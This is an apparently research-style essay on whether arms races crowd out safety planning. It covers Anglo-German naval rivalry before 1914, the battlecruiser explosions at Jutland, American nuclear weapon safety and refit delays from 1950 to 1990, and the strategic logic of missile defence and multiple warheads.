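Fisher's successor, Admiral Arthur Wilson, was just as opposed to a naval staff, which he thought suited armies but not navies. In August 1911, during a crisis with Germany over Morocco, Asquith called a secret meeting to compare the two services' plans. According to *British Military Leaders Strategize for Possible War with Germany* (2011), on the history blog 100 Years WWI, the army set out the likely German moves and its own replies, while the Admiralty relied on a naval blockade. Ministers found the navy's presentation so poor that Asquith sent Winston Churchill to the Admiralty that October. Churchill removed Wilson and announced a war staff in January 1912.

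Historians disagree about how bad the navy's planning was. Clemmesen (2014), in *The Royal Navy North Sea War Plan 1907-1914*, argues that from 1907 Fisher and Wilson had a coherent plan to destroy the German fleet quickly in the North Sea so that Britain would not need to send its army to the Continent. Buckey (2013), in *Forging the Shaft of the Spear of Victory*, also rejects the view that the Admiralty was stuck in its habits. If they are right, the navy had a plan in 1911, but nobody outside a small circle had examined it.

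The new staff soon showed why such examination matters. In the 1912 manoeuvres the navy tested a line of patrol ships in the middle of the North Sea, and Churchill concluded that an enemy could easily break through it. He later proposed opening a war by sending destroyers in force to the German coast. Herbert Richmond, the staff's assistant director of operations, strongly criticised the proposal in writing, and everyone else who read the proposal also condemned it. By 1914 the navy had settled on a distant blockade, which kept the main fleet away from German mines and torpedoes.

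This is a weak case of crowding out. A war staff is only partly for stability planning, since its main job is to win wars. Dreadnoughts did not take money or people from the staff, because there had never been one, and the admirals objected to it on grounds of secrecy, control and naval tradition. The rivalry with Germany helped to create the staff, since the crisis of 1911 exposed the lack of one. The best evidence for crowding out is minor. In May 1914, the staff's planned division for protecting trade was still waiting for the Treasury's approval, even though the officer chosen to lead it expected crippling losses of merchant ships in the first weeks of a war.

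### What the German fleet displaced

Germany was a land power, and it funded its fleet partly at the army's expense. Brose puts the army's 1904 budget at £36.6 million and the navy's at £10.7 million, or 23 per cent of the total. The navy's budget then doubled by 1911–12. According to *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016), army budgets across the Continent grew very slowly or not at all in the first decade of the century. If the German army's budget grew by 2 per cent a year, the navy's share reached about 34 per cent. On that assumption, total German defence spending grew by less than 5 per cent a year, well below Wallace's threshold for an arms race, even though naval spending grew by almost 12 per cent a year.

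The fleet was only one reason the army stayed small. Stevenson notes that the General Staff wanted more soldiers, but the War Ministry feared that expansion would lower the army's quality and make it less reliable for putting down unrest at home. In *My Memoirs*, Tirpitz later agreed that the army had been too small. He blamed the chancellor, whose 1911 army bill was not big enough, and the lateness of the 1913 bill, an explanation that suited him because his navy had been taking money the army could have used.

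In the winter of 1911–12, the German government again gave the army priority over new dreadnoughts. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Analyzing Germany's Downfall* (2018) describes the army's expansion of 1912 as coming largely at the navy's expense. The government changed its priorities partly because of Britain's building programme and Russia's recovery from its defeat by Japan, and partly because the Moroccan crisis had suggested that the fleet was little use for putting pressure on other countries. The government was also running out of money. It had great difficulty raising new taxes and, according to figures in Hansard (1911), planned to borrow 24 per cent of the navy's budget for 1911–12.

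Building battleships instead of army divisions, however, was a choice between weapons, and does not show that the race weakened safeguards or stability planning. Complaints from inside the navy are more relevant. In *Decay*, Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024) report that fleet officers kept asking Tirpitz for more personnel, higher pay, and more time and money for training. He gave them more ships instead, which they found increasingly hard to man. Training resembles operational testing because realistic exercises show crews what does not work. German war planning also had gaps. The General Staff's 1914 war plan included no naval operation, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute, the navy had no war plan of its own.

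This case comes closer to a race crowding out training. The same budget had to pay for ships and training, and Tirpitz favoured ships to keep up with Britain. Germany's tax system made money tighter but did not determine how the navy divided it. The harm is unclear, however, because the German crews did rather well when the fleets finally met.

### Why three battlecruisers blew up at Jutland

The British and German fleets met off the Danish coast on 31 May 1916, with 151 British warships against 99 German. Britain kept control of the North Sea but suffered 6,768 killed and wounded to Germany's 3,058, according to *The Battle of Jutland* (Brooks, 2016). Much of the difference came from the explosions of three battlecruisers, Indefatigable, Queen Mary and Invincible, which killed more than 3,000 men. Lambert (1998), in *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?*, stresses that each ship had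 taken only a few hits before an internal explosion destroyed it in seconds.

A battlecruiser's gun turret stood above a magazine, the armoured store for its ammunition. Hoists carried up the shells and silk bags of cordite, the explosive that propelled them. Safety doors and handling rules limited how much cordite lay exposed at once, to keep a fire in the turret from spreading down to the magazine.

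Nicholas Lambert's explanation, as summarized in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, is that crews bypassed these precautions by stacking bags of cordite inside the turrets to fire faster. The naval history site Naval Gazing (2018) adds that crews stored extra charges with no protection and removed most of the doors that would have stopped a flash.

The standard explanation is that battlecruisers gave up armour for speed, and Lambert concedes that nearly all authorities consider their protection inadequate. Other accounts blame the cordite. Jutland 1916's *Ordnance* calls it dangerously unstable, and Brooks agrees that British propellant fires were more likely than German ones to turn into magazine explosions. Vice-Admiral Chambers, in a newspaper article that the Press Association reported in *The Battle of Jutland*, blamed the lack of any device to isolate the magazines from a fire at the guns.

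These explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. For a ship to blow up in this way, a shell has to get through the armour and set fire to charges in the turret, and the flash has to find an open route to a magazine whose contents explode instead of burning slowly. Better armour, stricter handling, better doors or a more stable propellant might each have broken the sequence. Brooks also faults the tactics, and thinks Indefatigable and Queen Mary would probably have survived if Vice-Admiral David Beatty, who commanded the battlecruisers, had brought all ten of his big ships against the five German ones at the start.

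Beatty's flagship, Lion, offers the best evidence that handling mattered. Its gunner, Alexander Grant, had found the same bad habits when he came aboard and, with the captain's support, brought back the old magazine rules. Lion survived a serious hit on one turret. It was a near-sister of Queen Mary, with similar armour and the same kind of propellant, so handling is a plausible reason for the different outcomes. But differences between the hits could also have mattered, and one ship's survival is too little evidence to be sure.

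The shipbuilding race was at most indirectly responsible for the explosions. Fisher chose the thin armour in 1904 and 1905, before Germany was the navy's main concern, and the cordite had no obvious connection with competition. The handling is more plausibly linked to it, because crews set aside a safeguard to outshoot a rival. But they did so in the middle of a war, several years after the shipbuilding race had peaked, and any navy that prizes rapid fire may be tempted to do the same.

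Even so, the case is a useful warning about speed. Grant trained Lion's magazine crews to supply cordite faster than the guns could fire it while following every safety rule. The other crews had accepted a terrible risk for speed they could have gained safely. In the terms of the race models, they acted on a belief in a trade-off between safety and performance that practice could have removed. The rest of the navy tightened its procedures after the battle.

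### The failed talks

British and German leaders tried several times to limit the race, without success. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow began pressing Tirpitz for concessions in 1908, and his successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, opened negotiations with the British ambassador in late 1909. The two governments also discussed exchanging information about their navies, a confidence-building measure aimed at the kind of misjudgement that produced the 1909 scare, but they never agreed to do so.

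The most famous attempt to limit the race by negotiation came in February 1912, when Richard Haldane, the British war minister, spent two days in Berlin. Britain wanted a substantial cut in German shipbuilding, while Germany wanted support for new colonies and a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a European war. That promise would have left France and Russia to face Germany alone, so the British government had little room to bargain. Germany was meanwhile preparing another navy law, which it passed that summer.

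Opinion in Berlin was more divided than this outcome suggests. Vice-Admiral Eduard von Capelle, Tirpitz's closest colleague, wrote in October 1911 that the fleet should grow no further and that reductions in step with Britain might one day be possible. But in *The Goals of the German Battle Fleet* (1911), he expected an alliance on equal terms in return, and thought the whole naval policy would be a "fiasco" if Germany became the junior partner. Röhl (2014), in *The battlefleet and the growing risk of war with Britain (1911–1912)*, shows that Bethmann Hollweg worked harder for an agreement while the Kaiser and Tirpitz insisted on building faster, even at the risk that Britain would strike first and sink the fleet.

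Bönker thinks the talks had no chance of succeeding, because neither side would accept an agreement to its disadvantage. Britain wanted to keep its superiority while spending less, a reasonable aim that conceded little to Germany. Most of Germany's civilian foreign-policy elite favoured a deal, but Tirpitz, the official with the most to lose from arms control, could block it. This is the clearest example in this case of a loss of authority, one of the five channels by which a race can weaken stability planning. Yet the race also gave the two countries a reason to negotiate, since Britain would not have sent Haldane to Berlin if Germany had not been building a fleet. It is hard to say that the race reduced arms control, because there had been so little of it before.

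### Whether the race helped cause the war

The argument that the naval race did not cause the war rests largely on timing. By 1912 Tirpitz was publicly calling that year's navy law his "last", according to Roads to the Great War (2017), a history blog, and tension over the fleets was easing. Seligmann (2024) notes in *Britannia Victorious* that the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Tirpitz and his supporters were losing influence. The war that began in 1914 grew out of a crisis in the Balkans. Bönker concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision for war, and reports that many historians of the Royal Navy now doubt it was even central to British policy.

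Stevenson gives more weight to the race on land. Germany passed large army laws in 1912 and 1913, France lengthened military service from two years to three, and Russia approved a four-year expansion of its army in July 1914. The German General Staff saw its chances of winning a two-front war shrinking. Niall Ferguson similarly argues, in Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, that Germany was pushed into war by its conviction that it could not win the arms race against its continental neighbours.

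Brose makes the opposing case that the naval race turned a European war into a world war by drawing Britain in. The U.S. Naval Institute goes further and calls British entry inevitable once Germany had built its fleet. It argues that without the German fleet, Britain might still have joined to preserve the balance of power on the Continent, but probably in a limited way. "Inevitable" seems too strong, because Britain also had Belgium and France to consider in August 1914. But even Bönker accepts that the German naval challenge influenced the British decision, and Stevenson considers it a major reason why the government and the public accepted war.

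The naval race was also connected to the arms race on land. The German fleet had helped drive Britain towards France and Russia, and its failure to impress anyone in 1911 was one of the arguments for enlarging the German army, which France and Russia then responded to. The naval race probably did not decide whether there would be a war in 1914, but it made British participation more likely and helped start the land race that frightened the German generals into risking war.

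## Nuclear weapon safety during the American build-up, 1950–1990

The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union left better evidence about safety than the naval race did, because American engineers recorded their disputes with the armed forces and the government later declassified some of those records. The fullest account is *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) by William Stevens, who spent most of his career at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the electrical and safety systems of American nuclear weapons. Stevens often criticises his own laboratory, which makes him more believable, but he was also a party to many of the disputes he describes.

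### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket that could also have carried a warhead to the United States. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. In November 1959 the head of Air Force intelligence, Major General James Walsh, predicted that the Soviets would have 50 of them by mid-1960, 250 by mid-1961, 500 by mid-1962 and 800 by mid-1963, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The columnist Joseph Alsop put the Soviet total at 1,500 by 1963, compared with 130 American missiles, according to Military Wiki.

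The Soviet Union had four long-range missile launchers in 1961. According to a CIA history (1975), the agency's quarrel with the Air Force over the forecasts began in late 1959, when two estimates started to count launchers as well as missiles. In September 1961, after new information arrived, analysts cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. The State Department published that estimate as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). British analysts had come closer with much the same raw intelligence, so the Americans' mistake was partly one of judgement. The Air Force also stood to gain from a larger missile budget, much as Vickers had from the naval scare of 1909.

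The scare affected how engineers built warheads. Sandia was working on a warhead for the first American ballistic missiles, and after Sputnik the project received the highest national priority. By early 1958, nuclear tests had revealed safety problems in the warhead's core, so the designers changed to the W49 and gave themselves seven months to develop it. They replaced the switch meant to keep the W49 from arming with a simpler one, and soon left the switch out altogether. They reasoned that the warhead was inert until the missile sent it two separate electrical signals in flight.

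A new Air Force safety group reviewed the warhead's design in January 1958. It noted that anyone who knew the circuits could set off the warhead with a little time and equipment, and proposed relying on guards to prevent this. Bob Peurifoy, the Sandia engineer in charge, instead added switches that would close only when they sensed the forces of a missile's flight. Sandia then ran a crash programme to supply the Air Force with retrofit kits by August 1959.

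Engineers working to a deadline set by Soviet progress dropped a safety device and had to put one back, which is good evidence that a race can endanger safety. But they said they dropped it because it was unnecessary, and Stevens does not say that they did so to save time. Schedules had also threatened safety before Sputnik. In about 1954, Robert Poole, a Sandia vice-president, told an engineer struggling with a faulty safety switch that a delay was unacceptable. Stevens took this to mean that some loss of safety would be acceptable. The engineer and his colleagues fixed the switch in time.

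### Always and never

Armed forces want nuclear weapons that always work when ordered and never go off otherwise. The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun* describes this problem, and Sandia made a film about it called *Always/Never*.

Making a nuclear weapon safer can make it less reliable. To take invented numbers, suppose a bomb has one switch between its battery and its detonators. The switch fails to close on command once in 1,000 times, and it closes by mistake in one of every 1,000 bad crashes. If engineers add a second, independent switch with the same failure rates, and both must close, the chance of an accidental detonation in a crash falls to one in a million. But the chance of a dud rises to about two in 1,000. An engineer may think the added safety well worth the extra duds, but an officer who has to destroy a particular target may disagree, especially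 if the new switch is less proven than the old one.

Early bombs avoided much of the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion because crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb until they needed it. In 1957 the United States began to deploy sealed-pit weapons, in which the nuclear core sits permanently inside a shell of high explosive. Sandia also developed batteries that needed no upkeep, and engineers called the resulting weapons "wooden bombs" because they needed almost as little upkeep in storage as a piece of wood. These weapons suited a force that had to be ready within minutes, but each one always contained everything needed for a nuclear explosion, and only its switches kept it from arming.

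Sealed-pit weapons also had to be safe if the high explosive went off by accident. A full nuclear explosion requires the explosive to squeeze the core evenly from all sides, but a fire or crash will usually set the explosive off at one point. A weapon is one-point safe if a detonation at one point produces practically no nuclear yield, which the Pentagon defined as no more than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

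Until the late 1960s, designers could meet a standard of one in a million by multiplying two probabilities. If an accident had a one in 1,000 chance of starting a detonation at the worst point, and a detonation there had a one in 1,000 chance of producing a larger yield, the weapon met the standard. In 1968 the Pentagon required the chance of a larger yield to be no more than one in a million wherever the detonation began, which made the standard for the worst point a thousand times stricter.

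Coded locks, or permissive action links, address a different danger, the unauthorised use of a weapon. In December 1960 members of Congress toured bases in Europe and came back worried about how well the United States controlled the weapons it had assigned to allied forces. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with them, realised that a coded switch he had seen at Sandia might help. President Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons in NATO in June 1962, and the laboratories received an extra $23 million. Many officers resented the locks, and the services insisted that the name use "permissive" instead of the original "prescribed", but they received the locks because the president wanted them.

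### Three crashes

The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, kept some loaded beside their runways and others in the air around the clock so that some would survive a surprise attack. Airborne alert protected the country's second-strike capability but made accidents more likely, so one part of stability planning worked against another.

In January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, dropping two 4-megaton hydrogen bombs. Three of the eight crew died. According to the National Security Archive (2022), the break-up pulled the first bomb's lanyards, its parachute opened, its battery came on, and it went through most of the normal arming sequence. It did not explode because one switch, controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

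Parker Jones, a Sandia scientist, wrote eight years later that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, and that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes both judgements. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), Jones also found that three of the four safety devices had failed. "Failed" is a little misleading, because the devices seem to have operated as they would have in a real attack, since they could not distinguish an aircraft breaking up from a crew dropping a bomb.

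The second bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb broke apart when it hit the ground. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts. Boing Boing (2014) reported that the bomb could have detonated if the contacts had been intact. That looks doubtful, because without a parachute the bomb had completed less of the arming sequence than the first one.

So much depended on one switch because of a disagreement between two Sandia supervisors, not because of the arms race. In 1955 Don Cotter and Lee Hollingsworth had disagreed about whether a bomb needed both a low-voltage and a high-voltage safety switch. Each followed his own view, and the Goldsboro bombs came from the project of Hollingsworth, who thought the low-voltage switch was enough. Sandia had since designed a modification that would have made the bombs behave better in the accident, but the Air Force had not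 yet installed it. After the crash, the Air Force took all bombs of that type off alert until it had done so. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking whether the services made such changes promptly.

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares, Spain, killing seven of the eleven people aboard the two planes. The conventional explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium. There was no nuclear yield, so one-point safety had held, but the Americans had to ship about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants to the United States. The Navy took until April to recover the bomb that had fallen into the sea.

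The Air Force flew fewer airborne alerts after that. In January 1968, a B-52 with four bombs crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. The bombs' conventional explosives detonated, again without a nuclear yield, and cleaning up the plutonium took four months. The Strategic Air Command then ended airborne alert. The accidents were one reason, but new weapons had also helped make the practice, one of the most dangerous of the arms race, unnecessary. Stevens reports that missiles on land and in submarines had taken over the most urgent targets, and that the flights were expensive.

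### The standards of 1968 and the warning of 1974

Sandia assigned far more people to making sure weapons would work than to preventing accidental detonations. In the mid-1960s Tom Brumleve, an engineer at its California branch, pointed this out in a paper called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". Managers recalled the paper and kept one copy on file. But it started an argument inside the laboratory, and in February 1968 Jack Howard, a vice-president, held what Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety.

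The Pentagon was meanwhile rethinking its numerical safety requirements, which typically limited the chance of a premature detonation to one in a million without saying whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the weapons laboratories, saw that if the figure applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would carry a total risk of about one in 100, which no politician could defend.

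In March 1968 Walske set two limits on the chance of a premature detonation. In normal storage and handling, it had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, or about one in 100,000 for the whole stockpile. In an accident, it had to be below one in a million for each weapon involved. Walske wrote that he did not expect the new standards to add to the time or cost of developing weapons, which suggests that officials had not yet grasped how much work the standards would take to meet.

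Sandia set up a department for nuclear weapon safety that year, and *Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017) treats the creation of an independent safety organisation as a break with the past. The engineers could not crash a million bombs to prove that the weapons met the standard, so they looked for a design whose behaviour they could predict. By 1972 they had a design that enclosed the critical electrical parts behind a barrier with two "strong links", switches built to stay open in an accident. One closed only after an operator sent a specific code, and the other only when it sensed the right kind of flight. If each had less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing and the two were independent, the weapon met the one-in-a-million standard. A "weak link", a part that the bomb needed in order to explode, would break in a fire before the strong links could fail.

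The new system went into new weapons from 1977, but thousands of older ones were still in service. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, had written to Major General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that owned the laboratories, about the "Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile". Fowler said that seven types of weapon needed to be refitted or retired. His letter survives in an appendix to Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*.

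Stevens describes the official response as "mostly delaying actions". Sandia's staff began showing officials a board covered with weapon parts that they had burned and crushed. Don Cotter, by then the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons, was among those who reacted angrily. He had been one of Sandia's main advocates of safety switches, so he very likely understood the problem. Stevens thought Cotter and his colleagues took the briefing as criticism of how they managed the stockpile.

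### Why the refits took so long

In 1990 Congress asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, to review the safety of the arsenal. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), quotes an earlier presidential task group, which was distressed that engineers had identified how to improve safety in 1973 but nobody had begun modifying weapons until 1984. By 1990 only 52 per cent of the stockpile had the new electrical safety system.

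According to the documents, the refits were delayed mainly by competing weapon programmes. The Drell panel found that the programme for improving existing weapons had, within its limited budget, "given priority to the production of new weapons". Officials also left old bombs unmodified because they expected to replace them soon, but the replacements took years to arrive. Cost alone is a weak explanation for the delay, since the panel called the electrical system "relatively simple and inexpensive" and saw no technical reason to wait.

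Money mattered more in some smaller disputes. In the late 1950s Sandia redesigned the cockpit switch for bombers because a crew member could arm a bomb with two simple movements. The services declined to pay for the new switch, though it reached Strategic Air Command's aircraft in 1958. Later, the first bomb with strong links went to F-4 aircraft in Europe that lacked the equipment to send the code for one of those links in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crews to send it when they entered the code for the bomb's permissive action link, which he understood to be the latest practicable time. The Air Force instead bypassed the strong link during loading, so the bombs stood on alert with only one of their two main protections. The refusal to upgrade the ageing F-4s was probably about cost, but the choice of a bypass looks more like a preference for readiness.

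The Army objected to the flight-sensing switches in the W49 because it feared they would be unreliable. A project officer argued that they might interfere with the missile's own arming system as the warhead re-entered the atmosphere. Sandia's engineers had too little time to argue, so they turned the switches around to respond to the launch instead. The military had some reason to worry about reliability. A physicist at the Livermore laboratory had designed an early mechanical safety device in a hurry, and its moving parts later stuck in the oxygen-free interior of Navy warheads. The repairs were expensive, and Stevens says the Navy did not soon forgive the mistake.

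In the most recent of these disputes, officials put performance ahead of added safety. By 1979 the laboratories had an explosive that was very unlikely to detonate in a crash or fire, but it held only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the usual kind. In 1983 officials chose the usual kind for the W88, the warhead of the Navy's new Trident II missile. The safer one would have meant giving up about 10 per cent of the missile's range, one of its eight warheads or some of each warhead's power. The officials judged the safety gain minor because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. In May 1990 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, was still saying that the W88 met all current safety standards (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The Drell panel was less sure and wanted more data before production continued.

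### Safe or lucky

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that large organisations cannot run such dangerous systems indefinitely without serious accidents. He compared two schools of thought. One holds that backup systems, training and a strong safety culture can make hazardous technology very reliable. The other holds that complicated systems fail in ways nobody foresees, that backups add complications of their own, and that people hide mistakes to protect their careers and organisations. Sagan found the second view more convincing after studying the Air Force's records.

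Thule is one of Sagan's best examples of a precaution against false alarms creating a new way to cause one. The B-52 was watching the early-warning radar so that, if the radar suddenly went silent, commanders would know whether the cause was a Soviet attack or a broken cable. But if the bomber had crashed at the base and one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, exactly as in an attack.

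No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. The Drell panel commended the two responsible departments for this record and added that no accident had scattered plutonium since airborne alert ended in 1968. The Air Force therefore learned from its accidents, although it took three crashes over seven years.

The record is weaker evidence than it sounds. At Palomares and Thule, the conventional explosive in six bombs detonated without a nuclear yield. This would be expected if the chance of a yield was one in a million each time, but it would also happen more often than not if the chance was one in ten. The designers had much better grounds for confidence, including tests and calculations. But in the late 1980s faster computers let them model detonations in three dimensions instead of two, and the results showed that some warheads had a greater risk of an accidental nuclear explosion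 than they had believed. Sagan's claim that a disaster was bound to come eventually is hard to test. The more modest claim, that organisations will sit on bad news about their own weapons, fits the treatment of Fowler's letter very well.

### Whether the race was to blame

Safety work did not shrink overall during the build-up. There was little of it before 1957, when the arrival of sealed-pit weapons prompted the Pentagon to have a committee of officers examine 14 weapon projects. The Air Force founded its safety group the same year, and the group had completed about 70 studies by June 1960. As in the British navy before 1914, the race helped to create the office that was supposed to check the plans. The build-up still meets the first condition for crowding out, because officials shelved specific warnings and left known faults uncorrected for years.

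Competition with the Soviet Union clearly caused the haste over the W49. It was a less direct cause of the slow refits, which lost money to new weapons that the government was building largely to match or outdo Soviet ones. However, the long delay after 1973 included years of détente, when relations were better, and the refits began in 1984, during a large American build-up. The division of the budget therefore seems to have mattered more than how threatened officials felt.

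Bad management also slowed the refits. Two departments shared responsibility for safety, and the Energy Department's top post for nuclear weapons had no permanent holder for more than three years before October 1990. Military officers made up most of the safety review groups and reported to the service that wanted the weapon. These arrangements would have slowed the refits even without an arms race, but there would have been far fewer new weapons to spend the money on instead. The refits are therefore a fairly strong case of crowding out, and a much clearer one than anything in the naval race.

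Engineers had worried since 1974 that a fire on a parked bomber might scatter the plutonium in its short-range SRAM-A missiles or even set off a nuclear explosion. Despite Sandia's briefings, senior officials avoided the question until Senator John Glenn took an interest, the laboratory directors testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* published the story. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert bombers in June 1990 and made the peacetime ban permanent by the end of the year. The Drell panel recommended that independent "red teams" challenge every weapon design, and that designers have to prove a weapon safe rather than leaving critics to prove it dangerous. By the mid-1990s most of the panel's concerns had gone away, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, largely because the Cold War had ended and the government had retired many of the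 weapons.

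## Missile defence and multiple warheads, 1961–1972

While American bombers flew armed patrols around the clock, the United States and the Soviet Union also began working to avoid a war. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the theory in their 1961 book, *Strategy and Arms Control*. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they argue that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Their aim was broader than reducing weapons, and an article from the same year, *The Future of Arms Control*, even questions whether arms control would always reduce armaments.

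In September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), whose director advised the president, along with a committee of outside advisers. On 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In 1971 they signed two agreements on the same day, one to improve the hotline and one to prevent accidental nuclear war. Barnaby (1972), in *SALT and the Strategic Balance*, considered both agreements technical and subsidiary because they did not limit weapons. Still, the governments would hardly have wanted a hotline without their rivalry, so an arms race can evidently create stability planning as well as displace it.

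ACDA then tried to limit two new weapons. It largely succeeded with missile defences but failed with missiles carrying several warheads.

### Why a shield can invite an attack

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads. It can make striking first more attractive, even though it looks purely defensive. Suppose states A and B each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and A builds a shield that can stop 150 warheads. If B attacks with everything, 850 warheads still arrive. But if A strikes first and destroys 800 of B's missiles on the ground, B can retaliate with only 200, and the shield stops three-quarters of them. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to build more missiles and, in a bad crisis, to fire them before A does.

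In December 1966, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out nuclear war in 1976. The table shows his estimates, in millions, from the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*.

| American missile defence | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 |
| Light ($9.9 billion), no Soviet response | 15 | 15 |
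| Heavy ($19.4 billion), no Soviet response | 10 | 5 |
| Light, Soviet Union adds missiles | 90 | 75 |
| Heavy, Soviet Union adds missiles | 75 | 70 |

McNamara thought the Soviet Union would base its reaction on the figures in the last column. With a heavy shield, 5 million Americans would die after an American first strike instead of 80 million, a change Soviet planners could not ignore. They could restore most of the danger with 650 mobile missiles. If they believed the ability to kill 44 million Americans would deter an attack, they could offset each dollar spent on American missile defence with a dollar of their own. McNamara also warned that the shield would probably cost 50 to 100 per cent more than estimated.

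The United States was already reacting this way to Soviet defences. By 1968 the Strategic Air Command had aimed more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of the US land-based force, at Soviet ABM sites, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017).

### From Nike-Zeus to the ABM Treaty

The Army had wanted to build a missile defence since the 1950s. After Sputnik, spending on its first system, Nike-Zeus, rose from $12 million over three years to $237 million in the 1959 budget year alone. In the autumn of 1959, with fears of a missile gap near their height, the Army proposed a deployment costing $13–14 billion. President Eisenhower insisted on careful testing before production, and all but one of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported him. The arms race had sped up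 the research without pushing testing aside. McNamara later noted that if the Army had deployed Nike-Zeus, it would have had to tear out most of the system almost before it worked, because better radars and interceptors had replaced the design.

Its successor, Nike-X, also had problems. The first six tests of its short-range interceptor produced one complete success, two partial successes and three failures. Nobody knew whether the radars could tell warheads from decoys, or how many nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere would blind them. McNamara also worried about the software, which programmers would have to write in advance to cover every conceivable attack.

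President Johnson preferred an agreement with the Soviet Union and raised the subject repeatedly when he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, but Kosygin had no authority to bargain. That September McNamara gave a speech, summarised in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), in which he warned that a heavy missile defence would set off a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon" but announced a light one. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American archives, presents the light system mainly as a way to placate the public and the military.

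Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, redesigned the system to protect missile silos and renamed it Safeguard. The Senate approved it that August by a single vote, with critics attacking its cost and feasibility. The critics had good grounds, since a White House memo, *HAK FY71 Safeguard Decision* (1970), cites an Army analysis in which the first phase saved only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack. By May 1972, the White House's *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) conceded that Congress would not pay for the full system under any circumstances.

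The Soviet Union had also changed its mind about missile defence. In April 1970, when American negotiators suggested that each side defend only its capital, the Soviet delegation quickly showed interest. CIA analysts noticed that Moscow had scaled back its own defences, probably because it recognised that a determined attacker could overwhelm them, as Burr recounts in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001).

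Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country two sites, one near its capital and one at a missile field, with at most 100 interceptors at each. According to the official account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that neither country could expand them into a wider defence. Each side could check the other's compliance by satellite and other means that did not require access to its territory. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each, and the United States soon closed its own. The treaty lasted until June 2002, when the United States withdrew.

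It is less clear how far the theory of stability persuaded Nixon's government. In *Analysis of Strategic Arms Limitation Proposals* (May 1969), Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, warned Nixon that banning both ABMs and multiple warheads would raise Soviet retaliatory capability by more than 70 per cent. Kissinger counted this as a drawback, although by Schelling's reasoning a secure Soviet ability to retaliate would help keep the peace. Three years later he told Congress that limits on defences would reduce the incentive to deploy more missiles.

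Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) gives a more political explanation. The Vietnam War had turned many Americans against military spending, and by late 1970 Nixon needed a diplomatic success. This is probably right about Nixon's motives, but McNamara and ACDA had by then made a detailed argument for limiting defences, which gave Nixon a sensible basis for a treaty when he needed one.

### Several warheads on one missile

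A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target silo. With one warhead per missile, A can fire all 1,000 and destroy about 800, which leaves B with 200 missiles and A with none. A smaller attack also leaves A behind, because each missile it fires destroys only 0.8 of a missile on average.

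If every missile carries three warheads, A can aim one warhead at each of B's silos by firing only 334 missiles. The attack again destroys about 800 silos, but now A has 666 missiles left to B's 200. More generally, if a missile carries *n* warheads and each has a probability *p* of destroying a silo, an attacker can expect to destroy more missiles than it fires when *n* × *p* is greater than 1. This is impossible with single warheads, however accurate they are, but with three it happens once *p* exceeds a third. Both sides gain this advantage, so each also has to fear that the other will use it first.

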